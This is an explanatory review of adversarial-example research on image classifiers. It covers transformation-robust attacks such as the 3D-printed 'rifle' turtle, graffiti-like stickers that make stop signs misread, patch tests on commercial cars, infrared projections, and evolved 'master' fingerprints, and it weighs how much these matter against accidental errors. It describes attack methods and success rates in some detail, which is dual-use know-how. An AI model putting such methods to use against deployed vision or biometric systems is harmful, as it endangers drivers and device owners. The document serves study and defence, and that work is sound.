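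$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] \; - \; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\, t(x))\big]$$

Here *x* is the original, *t* is one transformation drawn from *T*, and *y*ₜ is the wrong label the attacker wants. The first term is the logarithm of the network's confidence in that label, averaged over the transformations. Its negative is the average cross-entropy loss. The second term, weighted by *λ*, penalises the average visible difference *d* between the altered and original versions after both undergo the same transformation.

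Suppose there are only two views, front and side. One candidate gets 99% confidence from the front and 1% from the side, and another gets 60% from both. The average logarithms of the confidence are −2.31 and −0.51, so the search selects the second. A search that used only the front view would select the first, the kind of image that Lu and colleagues had tested.

The program can't try every transformation, so at each step it takes a new random sample of them and follows the average gradient. For a solid object, it adjusts the coloured surface, or texture. For a given pose and lighting, each pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant, so the program can calculate the gradient with respect to the texture.

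Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs so that Inception v3 would assign each a wrong target label even after random rotation of up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling, shifting, noise and brightness changes. Across 1,000 random transformations of each image, the network gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average and the correct one 0.9% of the time. The researchers then made 200 textures for 3D models of ten objects, and the network gave the target label in 83.4% of random views.

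Finally, they 3D-printed two objects in colour and took 100 photographs of each from many angles. They had included random colour errors among the transformations to allow for the printer's poor colour accuracy.

| Object and target label | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Two objects are a small sample, and the attackers had full access to the network. But Lu and colleagues had asked whether any object could fool a network from most viewpoints, and the turtle shows that one can fool a classifier. It also weakens Graese and colleagues' argument about shifts and blurs, because an attacker can include them in *T*. Binarisation is harder to overcome. A search could include it too, but the perturbation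 would still have to push pixels across the threshold, which would put visible ink on a page of text.

Surviving more views generally requires a larger perturbation. Athalye and colleagues found that a picture needs more alteration to withstand rotation, shifting and rescaling together than to withstand only rotation of up to 30 degrees. Solid objects usually need even larger perturbations. All the altered objects remained recognisable, but some had noticeable marks. If the range of transformations is too wide, no perturbation will work. An extreme example is a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

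When the viewpoint hardly changes, a perturbation can survive the camera without being very visible. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes an attack on flat printed pictures that computes the loss from the network's output on the photographed print, not on the original file. With pixel changes of 2 to 16 out of 255, the attack reduced accuracy to zero in many cases, while printing destroyed the perturbations from ordinary gradient methods. The experiment used only six ImageNet images, and a program extracted each picture from the photograph before it was classified.

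### Stickers on road signs

Large perturbations are less of a problem for an attacker if people have another explanation for them. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed black and white stickers that look like graffiti. Their search minimises

$$\lambda \|M \cdot \delta\|_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\big[J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)\big]$$

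The last term is again an average loss over many views, with *y*\* as the target label. The views *x*ᵢ include real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles as well as computer-altered ones, because simulated transformations may miss some outdoor effects. *T*ᵢ moves and turns the perturbation *δ* to match each view. The mask *M* confines *δ* to the sticker areas, and NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

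To place the mask, Eykholt and colleagues first ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. They put the stickers where pixels still changed, because the classifier was most sensitive there.

They tested the stickers from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed the signs from a car travelling at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. The first classifier in the table recognised 17 American signs. The second used a German set of signs, with American stop signs added.

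| Alteration to a stop sign | Classifier | Target | Success from fixed positions | Success from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-sign poster with subtle changes | American | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers forming words | American | Speed limit 45 | 66.67% | not reported |
| Abstract stickers | American | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

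A majority vote over frames would not have corrected either classifier's errors on the abstract stickers. The car tests are also stronger evidence than photographs of a page, because distance and angle changed continuously.

However, the researchers had trained both classifiers themselves and had full access to them. They also cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it had during the search, whereas a car has to find the sign itself. With rougher, partly random crops, the first classifier gave the target label in 70% of cases and the second in 60%, though they gave a wrong label of some kind in 90% and 100%. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that Lu and colleagues tested the sticker signs on the best detectors of the time and found that the signs did not fool them.

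In December 2017, five months after telling readers not to worry, three of the same researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. Their attack fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, another standard detector, and some of their printed objects also fooled detectors. The perturbations had to be large. Eykholt and colleagues likewise reported that an improved version of their stickers fooled YOLO.

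### Commercial cars

An attack that fools a detector does not necessarily fool a car. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They knew nothing about the cars' networks, so they made patches to fool two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patches also working on the cars.

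The researchers used three published methods for hiding signs: RP2, the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' method, and two later ones, SIB and FTE. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which gave five functions to test. The researchers tested all 30 combinations of function, method and detector (there were two detectors) three times each, at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to see it.

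Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations never worked. The other two worked all three times, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between research models. Both successes hid a stop sign from the same car, called C2. One used RP2, which had an original transfer rate of only 18.9%. FTE had the highest original rate, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper, but it failed on all four cars here.

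Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it includes all the sales of each possible brand, although they tested only one model from each. They measured only what the car displayed, so the results don't show whether it would have stopped.

One possible reason for the failures is that the cars store signs they have detected. In tests, each car stopped in front of a sign for one or three seconds, the sign was hidden for up to a minute, and the car then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the detection until they had passed the sign, whereas ordinary object tracking usually keeps one for no more than about three seconds.

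Memory means that a hiding attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. Suppose the car has *m* opportunities and the attack succeeds on each with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{hide a sign}) = p^m \qquad\qquad P(\text{create a false sign}) = 1 - (1-p)^m$$

If an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding in each of five independent frames, it has a 3.1% chance of hiding a sign in all five and a 96.9% chance of creating a false sign in at least one. Averaging the success rate over frames would give 50% for both.

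Wang and colleagues used a version of this calculation to re-examine the three hiding methods, this time with full access to the detector. They measured how often each method hid a printed stop sign at distances of up to 30 metres, then estimated how often it would succeed against a car with memory travelling at ordinary speeds.

| Method | Average share of frames with the sign hidden | Estimated success against memory |
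|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in almost every frame from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car that remembers earlier frames would therefore have a good chance of detecting the sign late in its approach. This estimate, like Graese and colleagues' voting argument, treats separate views of a sign as independent. If detections tend to succeed or fail together across views, hiding a sign is easier than estimated.

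Memory does not fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars. C1, the only car without it, resisted all six attacks on its stop sign function. C2 was fooled even though it remembered stop signs. The attacks may have transferred poorly to most of the cars' networks. Wang and colleagues could not say why C2 was so much more vulnerable, because the manufacturers do not publish their designs.

Other parts of a driving system can also prevent a detector's mistakes from changing how the car drives. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested attacks on a complete system with tracking, planning and control. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), those tests showed that attacks could make the detector fail more than 70% of the time and still have no effect on the driving. But the 2026 paper also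 describes an attack by Sato and colleagues on automated lane centring, in which patches on the road made the vehicle leave its lane before a driver could have reacted. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking objects from frame to frame made attacks harder but did not stop carefully designed ones.

### Physical tests in 2026

Several tests from 2026 show that printed patterns still fool individual networks. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two paper bars over about 19% of a real speed limit sign and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary classifiers, two of them vision transformers, identified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. After training with the paper's method, the same four architectures were correct in 12. The patches were made for other networks, so an attacker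 with access to the retrained ones might fool them more often.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) covered a 1:18 model car in patterned film and photographed it from various angles and distances. The attack succeeded 72.76% of the time against convolutional networks and 70.63% against vision transformers. The attack succeeded less often than in simulation, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

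*AdROD* (2026), which presents a defence for detectors, includes a test closer to real driving. A car approached a patched stop sign from 20 metres away on a private road, and the patch began to fool an unprotected YOLO detector at frame 126. The later failures would not have mattered to a car that had already detected the sign and remembered it. According to the paper, a car is likely to break a traffic rule only if detection fails over many frames.

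Attackers may also be able to avoid the trade-off between strength and visibility. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, displayed patterns in near-infrared light, which cameras can pick up but people cannot see. They report high success rates against 12 sign classifiers at distances of up to 20 metres. Such a perturbation can be as strong as the camera can register without people seeing it, though the attacker has to put a light-emitting device near the sign.

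### Fooling images in front of a camera

All of these experiments altered a real object or sign. There is much less evidence on fooling images. In a footnote, Kurakin and colleagues credit Dileep George with noticing, in less systematic experiments, that photographs of such images also fooled convolutional networks, but they give no success rate.

A student project, *An attempt at understanding the differences between the representations* (2016), describes testing one phone app on one of Nguyen and colleagues' patterned images, shown on a computer screen. Through the phone's camera, the app labelled the image a car wheel, as AlexNet had, though less confidently. The student also gave eight other fooling images to two networks as files. A different copy of AlexNet gave four of them their original label, and Inception v3 gave none of them theirs. Changing the network may therefore disrupt a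 fooling image more than viewing it through a camera does.

The CPPN images will probably survive photography, because they consist largely of broad shapes and strong colours, which blur less easily than a faint perturbation. The ten-crop averaging in Nguyen and colleagues' search also favoured patterns that tolerate small shifts. Images of static, and nearly blank images with scattered specks, would probably do worse unless the search that produced them averaged over camera effects, as Athalye and colleagues' search did.

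The closest thing to a fooling image in the road sign experiments is a poster that makes a detector report a sign where there is none. Wang and colleagues estimate that SIB's posters would create a false stop sign in a system with memory 87.6% of the time when the attacker has full access to the detector, and 64.2% by transfer. But they did not test false signs on the four cars. The centre of the poster also resembles a stop sign, so a person might well recognise it. A true fooling image would have to produce the same detection without that resemblance.

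## Whether attackers or ordinary accidents make the failures matter

A printed pattern that fools a network through a camera matters to security only if someone has a reason to print it. But such failures might also warn of mistakes the network will make by accident, or show that it hasn't learned what a starfish is, even if it labels many starfish photographs correctly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, lists both real attackers and the gap between people and machines among the common reasons for this research. These three concerns need separate evidence, because a network that nobody attacks can still make dangerous mistakes.

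### Which attackers need an invisible change

Nguyen and colleagues imagined someone holding a sheet of white noise up to a security camera, and a web page with a background pattern that visitors ignore but that makes a search engine list the page under the wrong topic. Neither attack has to start from a particular photograph and change it invisibly. Nguyen and colleagues also worried about driverless cars.

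Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attackers would be limited to invisible changes. They sorted attackers by what they can get away with:

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with an invisible change | None found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that has to pass a copyright filter |
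| Anything that looks ordinary to people | A disguised face that has to pass cameras and guards |
| Anything with the required content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face for unlocking a stolen phone |

People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture is cropped or has a wide border. An attacker may prefer a subtle change because it is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer, but can use an obvious one if the subtle one fails. Yet more than fifty papers on defences assumed that the attacker receives a random image and can alter it only slightly.

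Gilmer and colleagues also compared the usual examples of adversarial attacks with simpler crimes. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no expertise and works in any light. A cheque altered to fool a reading machine would fail as soon as a bank teller looked at the picture of it.

If attackers have this much freedom, resistance to small changes may not protect a system. An attacker who can submit any photograph can try ordinary ones until the network gets one wrong, and a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs makes this easier. Gilmer and colleagues also tested Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network. Changing only the background around each digit, without limiting the size of the change, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle typically produced an error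 within six attempts.

Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in the paper with part of this argument. He argued that the total number of possible errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them on other networks. Images made by the fast gradient sign method are a vanishingly small share of all possible images, but they fool most undefended networks. He proposed choosing a network according to how often attackers are likely to appear.

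This choice can be put as a formula. Let *a*₀ and *b*₀ be an ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered and attacked images, and *a*₁ and *b*₁ the same figures for a robust network. The robust network makes fewer errors overall if the share of attacked images is greater than

$$q = \frac{a_0 - a_1}{(a_0 - a_1) + (b_1 - b_0)}$$

By RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues' network is the better choice if attackers supply more than 14.8% of the images. The threshold is only 1.5% for the top entry on the leaderboard, but a fairer comparison, between networks of the same size trained on the same data, would give a higher one. The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that attackers stay within the 8/255 limit. Gilmer and colleagues reject the second assumption.

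### What attackers have done to working systems

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, including people from Meta and the security company Norton, looked for evidence of what attackers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent web pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which human experts then had to check. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. They looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

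Working systems also have more protection than a single classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a four-layer spam detector at Facebook whose first layers block attacks that need many attempts. Few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful, and the sender doesn't get an immediate answer. That would seriously hinder a search like SPOOF, which tried up to 50,000 images for each class.

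The phishing data can't rule out gradient attacks, because it covers only pages the detector was unsure about. The experts would never have seen a page that an attacker had optimised until the detector confidently accepted it. An incident database has a similar gap, since victims may not know why a classifier failed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove attackers don't use gradients, and they call for forensic methods that could detect gradient use.

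*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their work for the lack of concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to hide a real network intrusion. It adds that real attackers have no access to the detector's gradients. On the lack of evidence, the paper repeats the earlier finding without a new search, and it covers network traffic rather than images. The documented attacks on image filters that Gilmer and colleagues describe, such as spam sent as pictures, use obvious changes.

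### One fingerprint that matches many people

The best evidence that an attacker could gain something from an optimised image comes from fingerprints. Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepMasterPrints* that random noise would not work, because fingerprint software looks for points where ridges end or split and found none in the noise. They therefore evolved images that look like fingerprints to both people and software.

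The attack by Bontrager and colleagues exploits the small sensors on phones, which read only part of a finger. A phone usually stores several partial prints and accepts a match with any of them. The researchers trained an image generator on real prints, then used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust its 100 input numbers until it produced a print that matched as many people as possible. The commercial program VeriFinger judged the matches. Each person in the data had 12 stored partial prints. The researchers tested the finished print on people whose prints the search had not used.

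The result depends on the false match rate, the chance that the software wrongly matches two prints from different fingers. If each person has 12 stored prints, the share of people an ordinary print matches should be at most 12 times this rate. The table compares this limit with the share that one evolved print matched. Bozorth3 and Innovatrics are two other programs that the search did not use.

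| False match rate | Limit for an ordinary print | VeriFinger | Bozorth3 | Innovatrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.11% | 0% | 0.83% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 22.50% | 2.78% | 3.61% |
| 1% | 12% | 76.67% | 31.39% | 25.28% |

Bontrager and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic setting. At that rate, the evolved print matched more than a fifth of strangers on VeriFinger, about 19 times the limit for an ordinary print. On the other two programs, it reached only two to three times the limit. A second print, evolved with a generator trained on inked fingerprints, matched 23.06% of people on Bozorth3 but only 0.83% on Innovatrics, so transfer between programs is unreliable.

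The search needed only a copy of the matching software, which anyone can license. It needed no gradients, so the lack of attackers who compute them is no protection against this method. However, the researchers compared image files and did not press an artificial finger against a phone. Their results show a weakness that someone could exploit, but they are not evidence that anyone has done so.

### Familiar objects in unusual positions

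Networks can also fail without an attacker. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a Tesla on Autopilot that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky and hit it, killing the driver. The paper suggests that the view of the truck may have been too unlike the training images.

Alcorn and colleagues tested Inception v3 on pictures of 30 detailed 3D models of vehicles and street objects. They changed only each object's position and rotation, which six numbers describe. The network labelled 83.23% of the pictures correctly when the views were common in ImageNet. With random positions and rotations, the median accuracy for the 30 objects was 3.09%. Turning an object by only 8 to 10 degrees sometimes changed a correct label to a wrong one. Real photographs of objects in unusual positions, such as overturned vehicles, caused similar mistakes.

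The 3.09% figure isn't an estimate of how often a car's camera would fail. Many of the random positions put the object far from the camera, so it appeared small, and most of the correct labels were for objects close to the camera. The network's confidence was also much lower than it is on fooling images, typically 21% when it was wrong and 41% when it was right.

AlexNet also misclassified 99.9% of the poses that had fooled Inception v3. This high transfer rate is weak evidence of a shared weakness if AlexNet gets nearly all random poses wrong anyway. Training on the difficult poses did not help much with new objects from the same classes, so a network can't easily learn about unusual views from a few examples.

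*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and more recent models. For each picture, both had to choose between the right label and a plausible wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. On rotated objects, people with unlimited time scored 98.9%, and the best of five networks trained only for vision scored 70.1%. Among models that handle both text and images, the Claude, GPT-4 and SigLIP models also did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on rotated objects.

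About half of the rotated pictures were chosen for the test because they had fooled another network, EfficientNet. On the pictures that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, the best vision-only network scored 82% and people were still nearly perfect, so the selection explains only part of the gap. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and one neural network, Gemini, came close to human accuracy on this task.

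### Errors on unaltered photographs

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-A, a set of difficult, unaltered photographs. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), they collected photographs from the web, ran a ResNet-50 on them, and removed those that it labelled correctly or got wrong with low confidence. After further checks by hand, 7,500 photographs in 200 classes remained.

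Despite its name, ImageNet-A consists of misclassified photographs selected from a very large supply, whereas adversarial examples are found by searching for changes to a given image. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Much of the dataset's difficulty was evidently specific to networks about as accurate as ResNet-50.

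According to *LAION-C* (2025), ImageNet-A and similar tests have become easier for the best models, which learn from huge collections of web images. But newer models still have trouble with some ordinary changes. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of common edit, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes, and found that the models were generally not robust. The edits also reduced accuracy on tasks that used the models' outputs.

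### Whether small perturbations predict accidental errors

If adversarial examples were a good warning of accidents, networks that resist small perturbations should make fewer mistakes on new kinds of photograph. Taori and colleagues tested this on 204 ImageNet networks. More accurate networks usually do better on any set of photographs, so the researchers first worked out what each network's ordinary accuracy would predict. They define the effective robustness of a network *f* as

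$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is its accuracy on ImageNet, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new photographs, and *β* gives the accuracy on the new photographs that is typical of ordinary networks with the same acc₁. If networks that score 80% on ImageNet typically score 68% on the new set, one that scores 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

On ImageNetV2, a new test set built by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure, resistance to adversarial perturbations had almost no correlation with effective robustness (−0.05). Resistance to noise, blur and similar damage had a slightly stronger correlation (0.24). The link Ford and colleagues found between adversarial examples and errors in random noise therefore does not extend to every kind of accidental error.

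There were exceptions. Two of the tests check whether a network keeps the right label across neighbouring video frames, which look almost the same to people. A third, ImageNet-R, contains paintings, sculptures and other depictions of objects. The last column of the table compares robust networks with ordinary versions of the same networks.

| Test | Effective robustness of adversarially trained networks | Change in accuracy on the new images |
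|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, average | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
| YTBB-Robust, average | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |
| ImageNet-R, best network | +22.7 points | +5.7 points |

On the video tests, the robust networks did better than expected from their low ordinary accuracy, but still worse on average than ordinary networks. Only the ImageNet-R result shows a practical benefit, and it comes from a single network.

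Adversarial training can make some accidental errors more common. ObjectNet consists of photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, with many of the objects outside their usual surroundings. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports that adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy on these photographs than their lower ImageNet scores would explain. The paper attributes the extra loss to the networks' greater reliance on misleading clues, such as backgrounds.

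Most of this evidence comes from networks that were much less accurate under attack than today's best. Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped with several kinds of new photograph, and even that helped inconsistently. The best adversarially trained networks now also use far more data, so they may do better on new photographs because of the extra data rather than the adversarial training.

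### Whether the network has learned the concept

Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village because good test results can hide a lack of understanding. Ben Goertzel, a researcher in artificial general intelligence, suggested a more specific cause in *Are There Deep Reasons Underlying the Pathologies of Today's Deep Learning Algorithms?* (2015). He suggested that both failures occur because networks lack internal representations of objects as parts in a particular arrangement, similar to the way grammar divides a sentence into phrases.

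Goertzel's idea fits the fooling images that contain red stitching but no ball. A network that represented a baseball as stitching on a round object should reject these images. The idea applies less clearly to adversarial examples, since a network could represent the arrangement of parts and still identify each part from fragile patterns. Goertzel offered the idea as a hypothesis. Later evidence that networks depend on local features is consistent with it but doesn't show that this dependence causes either failure.

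"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" also argues that people and machines differ fundamentally. Some networks are more accurate than people on ordinary images, yet small perturbations can make them less accurate than the least informed person. The guide therefore treats resistance to these perturbations as a measure of progress separate from accuracy.

Others think that errors on strange images reveal little about how a network performs in normal use. Goodfellow, commenting on the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, writes that the error rate on ordinary test images matters most when nobody is attacking. Gilmer and colleagues point out that camouflage and disguises deceive people too. Someone who overlooks a camouflaged moth may still know what a moth is, so a single kind of error can't settle whether a network has learned a concept.

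Reznik and colleagues also object to fooling images as a test. Classifiers learn only to tell objects apart, so a confident label for static is little evidence of where a network puts the boundary between lions and race cars. Their own recognisable images, on which robust networks and people often disagreed, are better evidence of a difference in concepts. The majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's answer 85% to 87% of the time, so the images were not merely ambiguous.

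### How researchers judge the field now

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that even resistance to small perturbations is "largely unsolved" after a decade of work. They accept that this is a toy problem but consider it useful, because a network that small changes can fool is not secure against an attacker with more freedom. The exact limit on the size of a change also lets researchers compare defences.

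They see two valid reasons for studying attacks. One is to find weaknesses in real systems, where even a loosely defined problem is worth studying if the harm is clear. The other is to advance scientific understanding, which they think needs precisely defined problems. They want each paper to state its reason, much as Gilmer and colleagues had asked seven years earlier.

Rando and colleagues are mainly concerned that research has moved to language models, where progress is harder to measure because an attacker can write almost anything and researchers often disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Automatic searches found stronger attacks on image classifiers than people did, but people still write better attacks on language models by hand. Rando and colleagues discuss the opposing view that newer models are harder to attack and that several layers of protection may be enough. They reply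 that this mostly prevents typical failures, and that a determined attacker can still get harmful answers from most models.

In laboratory tests, image models in 2026 still fail on nearly blank images and on images with small perturbations. Accidental errors have improved more, and the best models now do much better on many photographs that networks misclassified in 2019.

### Observations that would settle the disagreements

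The two sides disagree about whether an optimised image gives attackers anything that a disguise, a sticker or a stolen password does not. If investigators recovered an optimised pattern from a real crime, that would show that it does, at least in that case. Finding none would mean little until they have a reliable way to recognise such patterns. A more immediate test would be to put evolved fingerprints on artificial fingers and try them on current phones.

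Researchers disagree about whether resistance to small perturbations is worth measuring in systems that nobody attacks. They could train pairs of modern networks with the same design and data, use adversarial training on only one of each pair, and record the errors both make in actual use. If the robust networks made fewer errors than their accuracy on unperturbed images predicts, measuring resistance to small perturbations would help predict errors in use. Adversarial training would be worthwhile for these systems only if the robust networks also made fewer errors than their ordinarily trained counterparts.

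Fooling images may not show a lack of understanding if a network can be easily fooled by meaningless images and still draw the same boundaries between objects as people do. Suppose a network agreed with people as often as they agree with one another, even on recognisable images made to expose its disagreements. If searches still found static that it confidently called a lion, fooling images would be poor evidence that a network lacks the concept. The Potemkin village reading would gain support if fooling images instead became rare as agreement improved.
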